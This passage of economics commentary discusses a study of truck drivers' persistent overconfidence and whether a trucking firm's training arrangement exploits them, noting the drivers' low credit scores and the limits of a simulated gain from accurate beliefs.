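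The truck drivers give us reason to doubt that workers would protect themselves quickly. They got a new result every week and were still too optimistic after two years. At the second firm, Hoffman and Burks told some drivers that truckers tend to be overconfident. Those drivers' forecasts fell somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade.

It is less clear that the trucking firm exploits its drivers. It didn't create their overconfidence, and an employer that pays for training useful elsewhere has an ordinary reason to penalize workers for leaving early. The drivers also didn't have to pay for the training in advance, which many might have struggled to do. Among drivers with a credit score, 53% scored below 600, compared with 15% of Americans.

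The simulated gain from accurate beliefs assumes that the firm would keep offering the same pay and training. If accurate beliefs made training unprofitable, the firm might charge for it or stop providing it. Some drivers could then lose more than they gained from knowing when to quit.
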